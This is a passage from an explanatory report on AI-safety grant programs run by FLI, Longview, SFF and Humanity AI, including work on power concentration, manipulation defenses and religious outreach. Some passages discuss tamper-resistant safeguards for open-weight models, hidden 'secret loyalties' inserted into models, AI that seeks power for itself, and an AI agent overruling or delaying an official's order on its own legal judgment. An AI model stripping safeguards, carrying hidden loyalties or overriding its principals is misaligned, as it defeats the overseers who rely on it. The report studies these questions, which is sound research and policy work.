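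The risk index covers every type of government, including mature democracies. That is a good choice, because a government can acquire the means to suppress opponents years before it uses them, and an index based only on arrests and censorship would miss this. But an index based on capabilities could give two countries the same score for owning the same face-recognition system, even if only one has courts that can stop its misuse. The Cambridge team, if the index is theirs, will have to decide how far strong courts offset dangerous tools, and this decision could affect a country's ranking more than any measurement.

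FLI funded the Center for AI Safety, an American research nonprofit, to issue its own call for proposals on making the safeguards in open-weight models resist tampering. Developers could, for example, simulate attempts to train the safeguards away and adjust the model's parameters until such attacks become slow and expensive. If this worked without making the model worse at ordinary tasks, open release would disperse power at a lower risk. Researchers would have to test any defense before release against attackers who know how it works.

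### One query through OpenMined's system

Most AI companies train their models on text and images that other people produced. Publishers and research institutions have responded with lawsuits and restrictions, but few have the technology to control how others use their material or to charge for it. Andrew Trask's team at OpenMined planned a proof of concept for a *federated* system, in which owners keep their data on their own computers instead of moving it to a central store. The owners process queries there, decide who may use the material and receive a payment for each query.

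Suppose a farmer asks an AI assistant which kinds of wheat survived the last drought in her region. FLI's summary does not give every technical step, but a system with these features could work as follows:

1. The assistant sends her question to an agricultural institute, a farming newspaper and a seed company.
2. Each organization's computer checks the request against rules the owner has set. The seed company does not allow this assistant to use its data, so its computer rejects the request.
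3. The institute and the newspaper search their own archives, and each returns a short passage.
4. The assistant writes an answer from the two passages and names its sources.
5. The system records the two queries. The institute charges two cents and the newspaper one cent, so the company that runs the assistant owes three cents.

When a company copies an archive to train a model, the archive's owner usually gets one payment or none and can't take the material back. In OpenMined's system, a newspaper could raise its price or stop answering requests at any time. It would keep some power over the company for as long as readers wanted its new articles.

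The income might be small. At one cent a query, the newspaper would have to answer ten million queries a year to earn $100,000. If each query returned a full article, a company could also copy an archive of 200,000 articles for $2,000 by requesting them one at a time. The newspaper could limit the number of queries, return only short passages or forbid storage in its contracts. But short passages make the farmer's answer less useful, and a contract helps only if the newspaper can detect violations.

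The system would be most useful for information that is new or has never been public. It can't remove old articles from models that companies have already trained. OpenMined could make large developers share revenue, but a newspaper still couldn't afford to compete with them.

A single newspaper also has little bargaining power when the assistant can use a competitor's material instead. The 2025 proposal for collective bargaining by information producers would help. A group needs a way to withhold its material if negotiations fail, and OpenMined's software could provide one. Much would depend on who chooses where the farmer's question goes, because if the assistant's owner does, it also decides which publishers get paid.

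The size of the grant makes sense for a project that has to produce working software and persuade data owners to use it. It is larger than the largest award of FLI's 2015 round, $1.5 million for the research center at Oxford and Cambridge. FLI has not reported how many data owners joined, how many queries they answered or what they earned.

### Simulating a manipulated debate

Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal, proposed to simulate social settings in which people urgently need protection from AI-powered manipulation. The main example in FLI's summary is social media discussion before an election. Someone who controls both the platform and the AI used for manipulation could influence far more voters than an ordinary campaign could.

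Simulation appeals to researchers because they can't ethically spread propaganda in a real election to test a defense against it. A simple simulation might have 1,000 artificial users, each with political views and a list of accounts to follow. A language model would write their posts and reactions, and the researchers would survey the users before and after a debate about a ballot measure.

Suppose 40 percent support the measure when nobody interferes. The researchers then turn 50 of the users into covert campaigners, and support among the other 950 rises to 48 percent. In a third run, software labels suspected campaigners, and support reaches only 45 percent, so the defense removes three of the eight points the manipulation added. The researchers would repeat each run many times, since chance alone could move support by a point or two. They would also count how many ordinary users the software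 wrongly labels. If it mislabels 38 of the 950, it discredits 4 percent of them.

Such numbers would reflect the behavior of language models more than that of voters, because artificial users may be more polite than people, more alike or easier to persuade. Mila could probably trust a comparison between two defenses more than an estimate of how many votes either would save, but even the comparison needs to be checked against experiments with human volunteers. A propagandist could also use the simulation to test a thousand messages on artificial voters and post the one that worked best.

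A platform's owner has strong reason to deploy a defense against outsiders who manipulate users, but much less reason to use it against a campaign the owner supports. Mila's work would therefore help most when the manipulator and the owner are different people. If they are the same, which is the combination FLI fears, regulators or independent researchers would need enough access to the platform to run the defense themselves. FLI has published no results for any of the defenses Mila planned to test.

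### Measuring the risk of lock-in

Formation Research, which received the smallest of the three known awards, works on the part of FLI's argument that concerns lock-in, when a power structure or a set of values becomes fixed for a very long time. *Minimising Lock-In Risk*, an earlier funding appeal on Manifund, describes an organization that Alfie Lamerton would run alone for a year, adding one researcher if he raised enough money. The Foresight Institute's *Alfie Lamerton* lists his interests as totalitarianism, coups, concentrated power, and technical methods that could support better governance.

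FLI's $80,300 grant was small for the amount of work it was meant to fund: a model that forecasts the probability of different lock-in scenarios, descriptions of the most serious threats, ways to prevent them, and a benchmark for AI systems.

A forecast could divide a scenario into steps and multiply their probabilities. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a small group gains a decisive lead in AI, a 20 percent chance that it then seizes a government, and a 30 percent chance that its rule becomes permanent. The probability of the whole scenario is

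0.10 × 0.20 × 0.30 = 0.006,

or 0.6 percent. If each estimate should have been twice as high, the answer is 4.8 percent, eight times as much. Nobody can correct the estimates by counting past cases, because no such lock-in has happened. The model would still be useful for comparing interventions. If a policy halves the chance of the second step, it halves the total, whatever the exact numbers are, as long as it leaves the other steps unchanged.

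For the benchmark, a tester could ask an AI system to help a president abolish term limits, make the change irreversible and remove the judges who might object. The score might be the share of such requests the system carries out. This would measure how willing the system is to help with lock-in, but the danger also depends on whether the president has an army, whether other AI systems would help and whether courts still work.

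Choosing the requests would also be difficult. Germany's constitution forbids any amendment that would abolish its protection of human dignity. That rule is meant to be permanent, and most people would not want an AI system to refuse to help write one like it. A benchmark that treated all permanence as bad would reward that refusal. Formation Research would have to distinguish rules that protect people's ability to change their government from rules that remove it, and reasonable people will disagree about some cases. FLI lists neither a benchmark nor a forecast from the project.

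### Antitrust cases that involve national security

The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, received its grant to write a framework for balancing competition and security in AI. Its partner is the Institute for Law & AI, where Villalobos and Maas work. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department can challenge a merger that would substantially reduce competition, but the Defense Department may have its own view when the companies supply the military. In its summary of the project, FLI calls the existing guidance on balancing competition and security inadequate for AI. The Future of Life Institute's *Institute for Security and Technology* (2025) names Emma Hollingsworth as the lead researcher.

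FLI had discouraged projects that only did more of what governments already do against concentration. This grant shows that it would support antitrust work that addressed a problem specific to AI.

Imagine that three companies sell advanced AI to the military and two of them want to merge, saying that only a combined company would have enough chips to stay ahead of China. Officials using a sensible framework would first ask for evidence that the merger would bring this benefit. They would then ask whether the companies could get it another way, perhaps by sharing a secure data center while still competing. If only a merger would work, officials would have to weigh the benefit against the harm of leaving the military with only two suppliers.

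Security can also be a reason to block the merger, because rival suppliers can check each other's systems, so the Defense Department might agree with the competition agencies. A framework that treated security as an argument only for bigger companies would get some of the most important cases wrong.

The greatest danger is that companies could use the framework as an excuse. Evidence about military AI may be secret, so a competitor can't reply to it. If officials accept a vague claim about China, every large AI company will learn to make one. It would help to require a written explanation from the Defense Department, let a judge see the secret evidence and set a date for reviewing any exception. But an agency that ignored security altogether could block a merger the country needed, and politicians might respond by exempting AI companies from antitrust law.

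Two outside organizations can't require the agencies to follow a framework, so the project succeeds only if officials adopt its ideas. FLI has not posted a finished framework or reported that any agency uses one.

### Longview's call of 2026

In 2026 a second funder, Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors and makes grants, issued a call on the same broad problem. Its *Request for proposals on extreme power concentration* closed on July 2, two years after FLI's first review round. Most initial grants would be between $100,000 and $2 million a year and last six to 18 months. Longview also offered money to individuals who wanted to move into the field, for example to pay for training or time away from teaching.

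Longview defines the problem more narrowly than FLI did. It wants to prevent a small group from gaining lasting control over everyone else, and it asked applicants not to drift into general AI safety, existing inequality or broad technology policy. It excluded partisan projects and attempts to influence elections. Applicants had to explain how their work would reduce the danger, produce something useful within months and plan for systems much more capable than those of 2026. They also had to consider whether their work could worsen other risks, including AI that seeks power for itself, which FLI had put under the same heading as human tyranny.

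The table compares Longview's 12 priority areas with the nine FLI projects that have descriptions.

| Longview's area | Work it invited | Closest FLI project |
|---|---|---|
| Foundational research | Threat models and new institutions | Formation Research |
| Situation monitoring | Tracking informal or secret deals between governments and AI companies | Bulletin and CalMatters |
| AI integrity and secret loyalties | Finding hidden loyalties and protecting models from tampering | None |
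| AI companies' policies | Public limits on what they supply to governments | None |
| Law-following AI | Deciding when an AI agent should refuse an order | None |
| Oversight of government AI | Records, audits and tools for legislators and judges | None |
| Autonomous weapons | Chains of command that don't give a few people control | Bulletin, through reporting on military AI |
| Mass surveillance | Model laws and disclosure of data purchases | The surveillance review |
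| Political economy | Taxes, redistribution and alternatives to nationalizing AI | OpenMined, in part |
| AI tools for citizens | Platforms for discussion and faithful AI delegates | CalMatters and Mila, in part |
| Computing power in democracies | Research on where countries build data centers | None |
| Field-building | Training, events and books | None |

FLI also funded work on antitrust law and safeguards for open-weight models, neither of which is named in Longview's areas. FLI's grants deal more with companies, the press and public debate, while Longview's areas deal more with what happens inside an AI company or a government. Some of this difference comes from comparing FLI's grants with Longview's topics, since funders do not receive good proposals on everything they want to fund.

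Longview made specific suggestions. In the area of AI integrity, for example, one method it suggested was to compute a *hash* of a model's parameters, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters even one number. An independent auditor could examine a model and record its hash in a registry. An army would compute the hash again before installing the model, and a different result would mean that the model was not the one the auditor had approved.

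A matching hash proves only that the two copies are identical. The hash would still match if an executive had inserted a secret loyalty before the audit and the auditor had missed it. Longview therefore also suggested tamper-proof records of training, limits on access to data and parameters, and attempts by outside experts to expose hidden behavior. It warned that a government could use the same mechanisms to control who trains models, which would concentrate power in the government instead.

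Law-following AI partly addresses the problem of who gives a system its orders, which FLI's 2015 categories left open. Suppose a police chief uses an emergency decree to order an AI agent to freeze the bank accounts of protest leaders. The order looks valid, but the agent predicts that a court would overturn it. If the agent obeys, the protest may be over before a judge rules, but if it refuses, a machine has overruled an official based on its own legal forecast. As a compromise, the agent could delay the order and notify a judge, but that works only while judges are independent. Law-following AI also offers no protection when the law itself permits abuse.

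Longview and FLI seem furthest apart on computing power. Longview argues that power is less likely to become dangerously concentrated if several democracies have large data centers and stay well ahead of authoritarian countries. Spreading data centers across allies would prevent one government from controlling them all, but the same few companies might own every site. Trying to stay ahead could also encourage the race that FLI hoped its global institutions would prevent. Longview asked for research on these effects, so its grantees may find that the policy does less good than Longview expects.

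The two calls share several concerns, but there is no evidence that FLI's led to Longview's. Forethought's report on AI-enabled coups came out between them, and Longview's account of how a small group could gain control closely matches the report's. This doesn't prove that the report influenced Longview either, since people in a small field read the same work and talk to one another.

### The Freedom and Fairness tracks

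The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) began to fund related work in 2024, the same year as FLI's call. It advises wealthy donors on grants, chiefly Jaan Tallinn, who co-founded FLI, so the two organizations could have exchanged ideas. However, SFF's *S-Process Tracks* attributes the new program to a concern that reviewers who look for political consensus tend to neglect values associated with the left or the right. SFF therefore created one track for fairness and one for freedom, each with reviewers who strongly support that value.

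SFF considers a society fair if people's chances in life don't depend on avoidable accidents such as where they were born, and free if people can pursue their goals without arbitrary interference from the powerful. AI could threaten fairness and freedom by making authority easier to exercise and by letting people with an advantage make that advantage permanent.

For its 2026 round, the Survival and Flourishing Fund set aside $2 million to $4 million for each track, with three reviewers per track. According to *SFF 2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement*, the Freedom Track covers privacy, property, freedom of association and free speech, including whether speech can be heard when so much competes for attention. It also supports self-governing territories that regulate technology in different ways, provided they respect human rights and avoid harming others. That is hard to combine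 with the single global AGI institution that some of FLI's applicants designed, because a country can't choose its own AGI policy if a global body sets it for everyone.

SFF's Fairness Track covers monopolies in advanced AI, discrimination, and the interests of the global majority (people outside the rich Western countries). It includes both wider access to AI and wider representation in decisions about AI. FLI had rejected projects that offered only access, so the two funders are close on this point, although SFF is willing to count access as a benefit in itself.

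Each SFF reviewer estimates how much good another dollar would do at an organization and how quickly that benefit declines. Suppose a reviewer has $300,000 and scores the first, second and third $100,000 at 10, 6 and 3 for organization A, and at 8, 5 and 2 for organization B. The three highest scores are 10, 8 and 6, so A gets $200,000 and B gets $100,000. The donor then decides how much to rely on each reviewer.

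The first detailed figures show that a track's name is a poor guide to where its money goes. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* reports $34.33 million in recommended grants. Reviewers on the Freedom Track recommended $13.99 million, more than three times the upper estimate for their track, while those on the Fairness Track recommended only $1.8 million. But SFF also sorted the money by what applicants wanted to do:

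| Aim of the application | Recommended funding |
|---|---|
| Neither fairness nor freedom | $18.91 million |
| Both | $10.71 million |
| Fairness only | $3.60 million |
| Freedom only | $1.11 million |

Reviewers could support any eligible application, and SFF acknowledged that they often crossed track boundaries. The Freedom reviewers' largest recommendation was $1,561,000 for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is better known for research on the risk of losing control of AI. They also recommended $689,000 for the Alignment of Complex Systems group in Prague, where Kulveit works. His paper on gradual disempowerment is directly about people losing power, so that grant fits the track's purpose much better. The $13.99 million therefore includes money for work that isn't aimed at power concentration, and even the $15.42 million for projects with either aim includes work on other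 subjects.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund does not divide its 2026 grants by track. One of them, $250,000 to Pronomos Capital Management, supports education and advocacy for self-governing jurisdictions, which matches an aim of the Freedom Track. Two other grants are for winners of FLI's power concentration grants. The Center for AI Safety is to receive $135,000, plus up to $357,000 if it raises matching donations, and Convergence Analysis is to receive $35,000. Both grants are for general support, so the organizations need not spend the money on power concentration work.

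## 2025 to 2026: Grants for public engagement, religious communities and positive visions

The power concentration grants went mainly to researchers, journalists and software developers. In two later calls, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) looked for applicants who could organize other people, such as trade unionists, parents and clergy. It ran both calls through its Outreach Program instead of the Futures Program. Over the same period, FLI funded stories and other visions of a good future, mostly through grants without an open call.

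### Why FLI wanted more people in the debate

The Future of Life Institute's *Multistakeholder Engagement for Safe and Prosperous AI* describes the AI debate as "something of a closed shop" for a few technology executives, policymakers and think tanks. FLI offered up to $5 million to broaden the debate, partly for fairness, since AI will affect everyone, and partly to influence lawmakers. FLI believes many lawmakers understand that a race to build more powerful AI is dangerous but doubt that voters care, while technology companies lobby them heavily. It argued that if unions, churches and neighborhoods organized, lawmakers would see that voters care and have a reason to act.

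FLI cited polls showing public alarm and later commissioned or ran its own. Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) reports a February 2026 survey of 1,004 likely US voters. More than eight in ten supported human oversight of AI and wanted companies held accountable for harm. Respondents chose between pairs of opposing statements, which probably overstates support because few people would choose careless development over oversight.

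A poll also doesn't show how much people care. A senator may know that 80 percent of voters want oversight and still do nothing, because hardly any of them would change their vote over it. Five hundred parents who come to her office are harder to ignore. That is a good reason to pay for organizers instead of another survey, although the people who show up may not be typical of her constituents.

### What applicants could propose

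Applicants had until February 4, 2025 to send three statements of up to 200 words each, on the project, its expected impact and their track record. FLI then invited some of them to submit a full proposal of up to eight pages by March 17. It expected to give each project between $100,000 and $500,000 for up to three years, and it would pay one year at a time.

Some projects would educate people who shared a profession, religion or political outlook and involve them in the debate. Others would organize the general public. FLI's examples included a union teaching its members about AI, a webinar series, an online campaign with influencers, and large protests against "imminent AI threats and lawmaker inaction." Anyone proposing a protest needed a timetable and evidence that it would work.

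The Future of Life Institute strongly preferred professional organizers and people who had already worked with the relevant group. It wanted to reach both the left and the right but was unlikely to fund anything overly partisan. It discouraged requests for general support and proposals without measurable goals.

Measurable goals are harder to set for a movement than for a research paper. An organizer can promise that 2,000 people will attend a rally, and FLI can check the attendance, but neither can easily tell whether the rally changed a legislator's mind. Strict targets may therefore favor projects that draw large audiences over slower work, such as persuading a union's leaders to raise AI in their next contract negotiation.

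### The fourteen engagement grants

FLI funded 14 projects. Granted AI's *Multistakeholder Engagement for Safe and Prosperous AI*, a grant-search site's copy of FLI's page, lists some of the recipients.

Four projects are for workers. Blueprint for Free Speech planned to mobilize two large German unions, Ver.di and IG Metall, and the Greek union confederations GSEE and ADEDY. The National Association of Voice Actors planned a global summit on AI and creative work. The Catalyst Project planned to train students and workers in fields that AI is disrupting to build their own networks. Another grantee planned to work with unions through Talk to the City, an online platform.

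Two grants are for parents and young people. "Building Parent Power for AI Safety" would investigate parents' concerns about children's use of AI and press legislators and companies to respond. The Young People's Alliance would write a bipartisan AI framework. Two more grants support work with religious communities. One of them funds a study of where Buddhists might take part in AI safety.

Three grantees campaign on advanced AI itself. According to the Future of Life Institute's *PauseAI US* (2026), PauseAI US received $200,000 to spread the message "Don't build powerful AI systems until we know how to keep them safe." Another grantee wants to make an international moratorium on AI scaling seem normal, and a third warns about strategic risks from superhuman AI.

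The last three projects are about policy and corporate behavior. The Economic Security Project would challenge large technology companies in Sacramento, California's capital, and another grantee would run a hub for holding AI companies accountable. INHR would organize talks among the United States, China and the European Union on military AI safety. Those talks could be valuable, but they are the kind of expert discussion that FLI had complained was closed to everyone else.

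### A curriculum for churches and mosques

The Institute for Security and Technology, which also received FLI's antitrust grant, is the best-documented recipient. It works with AI and Faith, which brings religious perspectives to AI ethics. The institute's *IST and AI and Faith launch Religious Voices and Responsible AI Initiative* (2025) describes a pilot year with nondenominational evangelical churches in Southern California and mosques around San Francisco and Seattle. All three areas have large religious communities close to major technology companies.

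The partners planned to write lessons on how AI works and how it can manipulate people, with short videos and discussion guides that clergy could adapt. They also planned an online hub listing opportunities to comment on public policy. For example, a woman attending a session at her mosque might learn how chatbots flatter users, discuss what her religion teaches about deception, and then find out that a state agency is asking for comments on chatbots for children.

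AI and Faith and IST's *Religious Voices and Responsible AI* is now online, with a separate curriculum for each religion. The Muslim version has a five-unit participant handbook, a facilitator's guide and slides. These materials are among the few concrete results of FLI's later calls, but they don't show how many congregations have used them or whether anyone went on to comment on a policy.

The work has also led to contact between religions. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Building Towards a Beneficial Future Together*, two institute staff members, one from a church and one from a Muslim community, describe an interfaith gathering about *Magnifica Humanitas*, the Vatican's encyclical (a formal letter of papal teaching) on AI. Participants discussed how other religions might borrow from the text and dispute its assumptions.

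### The call for religious projects

FLI had worked with religious leaders before it created a grant program for them. In November 2024, for example, FLI says it helped organize a meeting in Abuja where Nigerian Christian and Muslim leaders agreed that they should take the lead on AI in their country. In arguing for religious leaders' involvement, FLI estimates that 84 percent of the world's people follow a traditional religion and says that the people who make the major decisions about AI either reject the idea of God or talk about building one.

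The figure shows how many people those decision-makers may fail to represent, but it doesn't show that religious people agree about AI. A Pentecostal pastor in Lagos and a Reform rabbi in Chicago may disagree about AI as much as two secular engineers might.

The Future of Life Institute's *Request for Proposals on religious projects* offered up to $1.5 million in grants of $30,000 to $300,000. Applications closed on February 2, 2026. FLI preferred projects that could show an effect within a year, because AI was changing quickly.

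Every proposal had to include moral *red lines*, meaning limits that nobody should cross. FLI let each group choose its own. Applicants could start with a general principle and make it more precise during the project. A church might begin with "no machine should replace human companionship" and then have to decide whether that rules out a program that reminds a widow to take her medicine and asks how she slept. The final rule might allow reminders but forbid a program from claiming to love her.

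As an example, FLI quoted a May 2025 letter from evangelical leaders to President Trump. The leaders supported rapid development of AI tools that cure diseases and solve practical problems, but opposed autonomous machines that are smarter than people and that nobody knows how to control.

FLI listed eight areas of concern, ranging from human extinction to the dignity of work. Under religious liberty, it asked how believers could refuse a technology the rest of society had adopted. A religious school might not want AI tutors, but that choice would mean little if the state wrote its exams on the assumption that every pupil had one. FLI also asked what kind of future religious groups wanted to work toward, so that they would do more than react to companies' products. Other concerns were chatbots that isolate lonely people and the goals of technology leaders who welcome a successor to humanity.

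### Sixteen projects, eleven of them Christian

FLI funded 16 projects, which the table groups by tradition.

| Tradition | Number | Projects |
|---|---|---|
| Evangelical | 4 | The Gospel Coalition's podcast and training; small groups in US churches; talks with leaders of the worldwide movement; a Wheaton College curriculum for pastors on social AI |
| Catholic | 2 | A New Polity event in Washington; education for Catholic leaders from a base in Europe |
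| Orthodox | 2 | A study of AI, children and the family by scholars from five churches; guidance for the faithful based on Orthodox theology |
| Other Christian | 3 | Online sessions for Presbyterian and other US clergy; red lines from a network of about 350 churches in more than 120 countries; the Latter-day Saint conference Organized Intelligence |
| Muslim | 2 | Ethical guidance in Pakistan; a declaration by scholars from the Middle East and North Africa |
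| Christian and Muslim | 1 | Training for religious leaders in Africa |
| Hindu | 1 | A consensus statement and moral limits on AI, from India |
| Jewish | 1 | Education for Reform rabbis and plans for interfaith partnerships |

At least six of the projects are mainly American. Four are based in or focus on Africa, South Asia, or the Middle East and North Africa, and two concern worldwide Christian networks. The list has no Buddhist project, although FLI had funded one through the stakeholder call.

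If FLI stayed within its $1.5 million budget, the average grant was at most about $94,000, slightly less than the $100,000 to $150,000 it expected most applicants to request. A grant that size can pay for a conference or a year of one person's time. It would be very little money to change opinion across 350 churches, but such a network can spread a statement through the bishops, newsletters and meetings it already has.

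### A podcast and a Magna Carta

The Gospel Coalition, an evangelical website, received its grant to discuss the "theologically sound use of AI" in a podcast, at a retreat and a women's conference, and in training for ministry leaders. The Gospel Coalition's *Introducing Silicon Spiritualities* describes the podcast as a series about work, worship, truth and power, hosted by Christopher Watkin, with a six-week course called "Get Ready for the Age of AI." ACL's *Silicon Spiritualities podcast with Chris Watkin* (2026) reports that Watkin began hosting it in early July 2026, about two months after FLI planned to notify the winners. The Gospel Coalition may have been preparing the series anyway, in which case the grant only expanded it.

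Much of the podcast is far from FLI's usual concerns. The Gospel Coalition's *How should churches use AI* introduces an episode on whether churches can use AI without letting it change what a church is. In another interview of about an hour, Watkin also discussed companionship, consciousness and why studying AI has made him more excited about God. The Gospel Coalition's timestamps list a six-minute segment on existential risk "and the problem of the human heart." FLI usually explains the danger in terms of commercial competition and systems that nobody can control. That segment's heading adds the human heart, which brings the problem closer to what churches usually teach.

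Organized Intelligence, the Latter-day Saint project, shows how FLI's direct grants and open calls can overlap. In 2025 FLI gave the Faith Matters Foundation $174,000 for the project without an open call, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Faith Matters Foundation* (2026). The project originally aimed to bring together Latter-day Saints from many disciplines to discuss what AI means for their beliefs about human beings.

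Through the religious call, FLI then supported a conference on human flourishing, work toward a "Magna Carta of AI" and a new multifaith council in Utah. The project has moved from discussion within one church toward rules that several religions might support. That could give it more influence in Utah politics, but a text that every council member can sign may leave out their distinctive beliefs. FLI has not announced a finished charter or a list of council members.

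### Direct grants for visions of the future

The Future of Life Institute's *2025 Grants* describes eight grants that FLI made outside its calls. The one most similar to the 2022 Worldbuilding contest went to the Foresight Institute, FLI's partner in the 2024 hackathon. FLI's *Foresight Institute* (2026) reports a grant of $485,000 to expand the Existential Hope program, which develops detailed pictures of good futures that could guide technology. The grant was meant to bring in people from more countries.

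The program includes a smaller worldbuilding contest for students and other young people. Existential Hope's *We're giving away $10K to map AI futures worth building* offered a $5,000 grand prize and five prizes of $1,000. Entrants had to invent a realistic world that AI had changed for the better, and could take a free 90-minute course first. Entries were due June 30, 2026. The organizers argue that people need a clear idea of a good future because they won't reach one by accident. Like the 2022 contest, this one is better suited to producing ideas than to testing them.

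FLI also funded HITRECORD, a media company, to make digital content about AI's risks and opportunities. The Institute for Family Studies, which researches marriage and child well-being, received $550,000 for a "Pro-Family, Pro-Human AI" project, according to FLI's *Institute for Family Studies* (2026). FLI's *AI Narrative Project* (2026) lists another $250,000 to encourage storytellers to cover AI safety in mass media.

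FLI gave far more to one organization concerned with safety than it gave for these stories and visions. The Future of Life Institute's *International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI)* (2026) records $1.95 million in general support for the association, which promotes research and policy. That is more than the whole budget of the religious call.

In its newsletter *AI at the Vatican*, FLI invited readers to enter a $100,000 creative contest, probably "Keep the Future Human," named after an essay by Anthony Aguirre. FLI had advertised a similar sum in 2022 for a contest in which every entry had to depict a world with AGI. A contest based on Aguirre's essay would instead start from the view that people should not build AGI, at least until they can control it.

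### Do the calls pay for a position FLI already holds?

*Dossier*, a newsletter hostile to FLI, argues that the institute pays religious groups to promote its campaign for strict AI regulation. Dossier's *The Missionaries of AI Doom* claims that FLI changes the theology for each audience but keeps the same political message. The newsletter also doubts that a movement of mostly secular people is genuinely interested in churches.

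*Dossier* reports that FLI representatives distributed the 2025 evangelical letter to journalists, and that Tegmark appeared on a panel with one of its signatories a few days later at a conference FLI sponsored. If this is right, FLI had helped publicize the letter that it later gave applicants as a model of religious leadership. This wouldn't show that FLI wrote the letter or that the pastors didn't believe it. *Dossier* is also unreliable about motives. It accuses a Latter-day Saint leader of treating "effective altruism" as the height of morality because he said that people still need it, which is a much weaker claim.

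FLI's own documents are better evidence for the objection. Both calls directed applicants to its "Our Position on AI" page to "assess alignment." FLI defined a positive future as one in which advanced AI benefits everyone as a tool instead of becoming an uncontrollable system. It also discouraged projects that dismissed the risks in the stakeholder call. Researchers who answered the 2024 call on development goals could conclude that AI made no difference, but an organizer who thought fears about superintelligence were exaggerated would probably have had no chance here.

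FLI can reply that the groups decide for themselves what to oppose. This is partly convincing, because the funded projects have different priorities, and some do more than put the case against superintelligence in religious terms. Wheaton College is concerned with the spiritual and psychological dangers of social AI, and the Reform Jewish project includes social justice.

Applicants can add limits of their own and give their own reasons, but they can't easily disagree with FLI about whether to race toward superintelligence. For example, a Hindu group that opposes programs that imitate dead relatives could fit the call, as could a Catholic group that opposes weapons that choose their own targets. But FLI would probably reject a project from a church that saw superintelligence as a gift from God, wanted it soon, and drew its only red line at AI-generated pornography, even if the church was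 just as sincere.

It is not improper to fund people who already agree with you. FLI states its position openly, and a pastor who was worried about AI before he applied is not selling his opinion by accepting money to travel and speak. But it is a mistake to treat the resulting declarations as a fair sample of religious opinion. Suppose 40 of 100 religious organizations oppose superintelligence, 30 welcome it and 30 are undecided. If a funder pays 16 of the 40 opponents to publish statements, a legislator who reads only those statements will think religious groups are unanimous.

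Surveys could correct that impression, and FLI invited proposals to poll religious communities. None of its 16 project summaries mentions a poll.

FLI also barred recipients in the religious call from spending the money on lobbying, as US law defines it, or on supporting political candidates. For charities, lobbying broadly means trying to influence particular legislation. A rabbi could use the grant to teach that nobody should build uncontrollable machines, but not to ask her congregation to call a senator about a specific bill. The rule still allows much other advocacy, and FLI listed "policy efforts" among the activities it might support. A group could also spend the grant on a conference it had already planned to fund, then use the money it saved for lobbying.

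The stakeholder call had no similar clause, and some of its grants are for political campaigns. The parents' project is meant to produce legislative action, and PauseAI US's message is close to FLI's position. The curriculum for churches and mosques is more educational, though its hub also directs people toward policy decisions.

Journalism is harder to classify. The Future of Life Institute's *Bureau of Investigative Journalism* (2026) describes a $487,000 grant that funds reporting meant to influence AI regulation but gives FLI no editorial control. Reporters can therefore publish findings that embarrass FLI, though the grant's purpose may still affect which companies they investigate first.

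### Humanity AI's open call

Humanity AI, a coalition of ten philanthropies, opened a call in September 2026 with a similar complaint about who gets a say. The coalition has committed $500 million to a "people-centered future" for AI, according to MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI*. Its first grants, worth more than $18 million, included $500,000 each for two established policy organizations, the AI Now Institute and the Center for Democracy and Technology, according to Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants*.

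Humanity AI's new *Open Call for Proposals* offers $10 million in grants of $75,000 to $1 million for projects in education, labor, or the arts and humanities. The people AI affects most must set each project's goals and lead it. Humanity AI describes the call as the first of its kind, although FLI had sought proposals from unions and other affected groups more than a year and a half earlier.

| | FLI stakeholder call | FLI religious call | Humanity AI |
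|---|---|---|---|
| Total | Up to $5 million | Up to $1.5 million | $10 million |
| Each grant | $100,000 to $500,000 | $30,000 to $300,000 | $75,000 to $1 million |
| Applicants | Any country | Any country | United States |
| Payment | One year at a time | One year at a time | At the start, where feasible |
| Research | Allowed if it helps engage a group | Allowed | Not on its own |

The two funders would treat some applicants differently. Suppose a nurses' union wants to stop a hospital from using software that sets shifts without considering fatigue. This fits Humanity AI's call, since the nurses chose the problem and work under the software. To win FLI's money, the union would probably have had to connect its complaint to the wider movement for safe AI. A union that wanted an international ban on superintelligence would have been a natural candidate for FLI, but it would need to show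 Humanity AI that its members had set this goal and that it belonged under labor.

Humanity AI also has its own position, which is that AI should enhance workers instead of replacing them, and it funds communities that challenge AI they consider harmful. A union that welcomed full automation in return for a basic income might struggle to qualify. Its three areas do not include religious groups, so a mosque would have to apply through a school, a workplace or an arts project.

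The funders differ most clearly on open models. Humanity AI gives priority to open-weight and open-source AI when a project depends on an AI model, because it wants communities to control the technology they use. FLI is more wary, because users can remove the safeguards from such models. Humanity AI's preference makes sense for a model that helps with lesson plans, but FLI's objection becomes stronger if the policy also covers models that could help someone build a weapon.

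## How the later calls compare with the 2015 categories, and whom they reached

Between 2024 and 2026 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) made 59 grants through five calls on the development goals, global institutions, power concentration, stakeholder engagement and religious projects. Computer science projects had won 25 of the 37 grants in 2015. Only three or four of the 59 later grants fit the 2015 categories of verification, validity, security or control, even on a generous reading. Many of the others are closer to the economic, legal and ethical topics on the 2015 agenda, and about half fall outside it.

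### Sorting the grants

The 2015 agenda was a list of research topics, so the comparison depends on what each grantee planned to do. A project fits the technical categories if a substantial part of it would test or improve an AI system, or a defense against one, under one of the four headings. It fits the agenda's economic, legal or ethical part if it would study a subject listed there, such as jobs, incomes, privacy or weapons, or propose laws, institutions or moral rules for AI. Projects that would only teach, report, organize or campaign fit neither, as do studies of subjects outside the agenda, such as maternal deaths. Doubtful cases count as fitting the agenda, so the table probably understates how far FLI moved away from it.

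| Call | Technical | Economic, legal or ethical | Neither | No description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development goals | 0 | 2 | 8 | 0 |
| Global institutions | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Power concentration | 3 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Stakeholder engagement | 0 | 2 | 12 | 0 |
| Religious projects | 0 | 9 | 7 | 0 |
| Total | 3 | 23 | 29 | 4 |

The Future of Life Institute describes only nine of its 13 power concentration projects, which leaves 55 grants to classify. About 5 percent of them are technical, 42 percent are economic, legal or ethical, and 53 percent fit neither group.

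### The borderline cases

The Center for AI Safety's call for tamper-resistant safeguards is the clearest technical case because it falls under security, though the fit is imperfect. The 2015 agenda defined security as protection against unauthorized parties, whereas anyone who downloads an open-weight model usually has permission to modify it. But the developer did not intend people to remove the safeguards, and the engineering problem is much the same in both cases.

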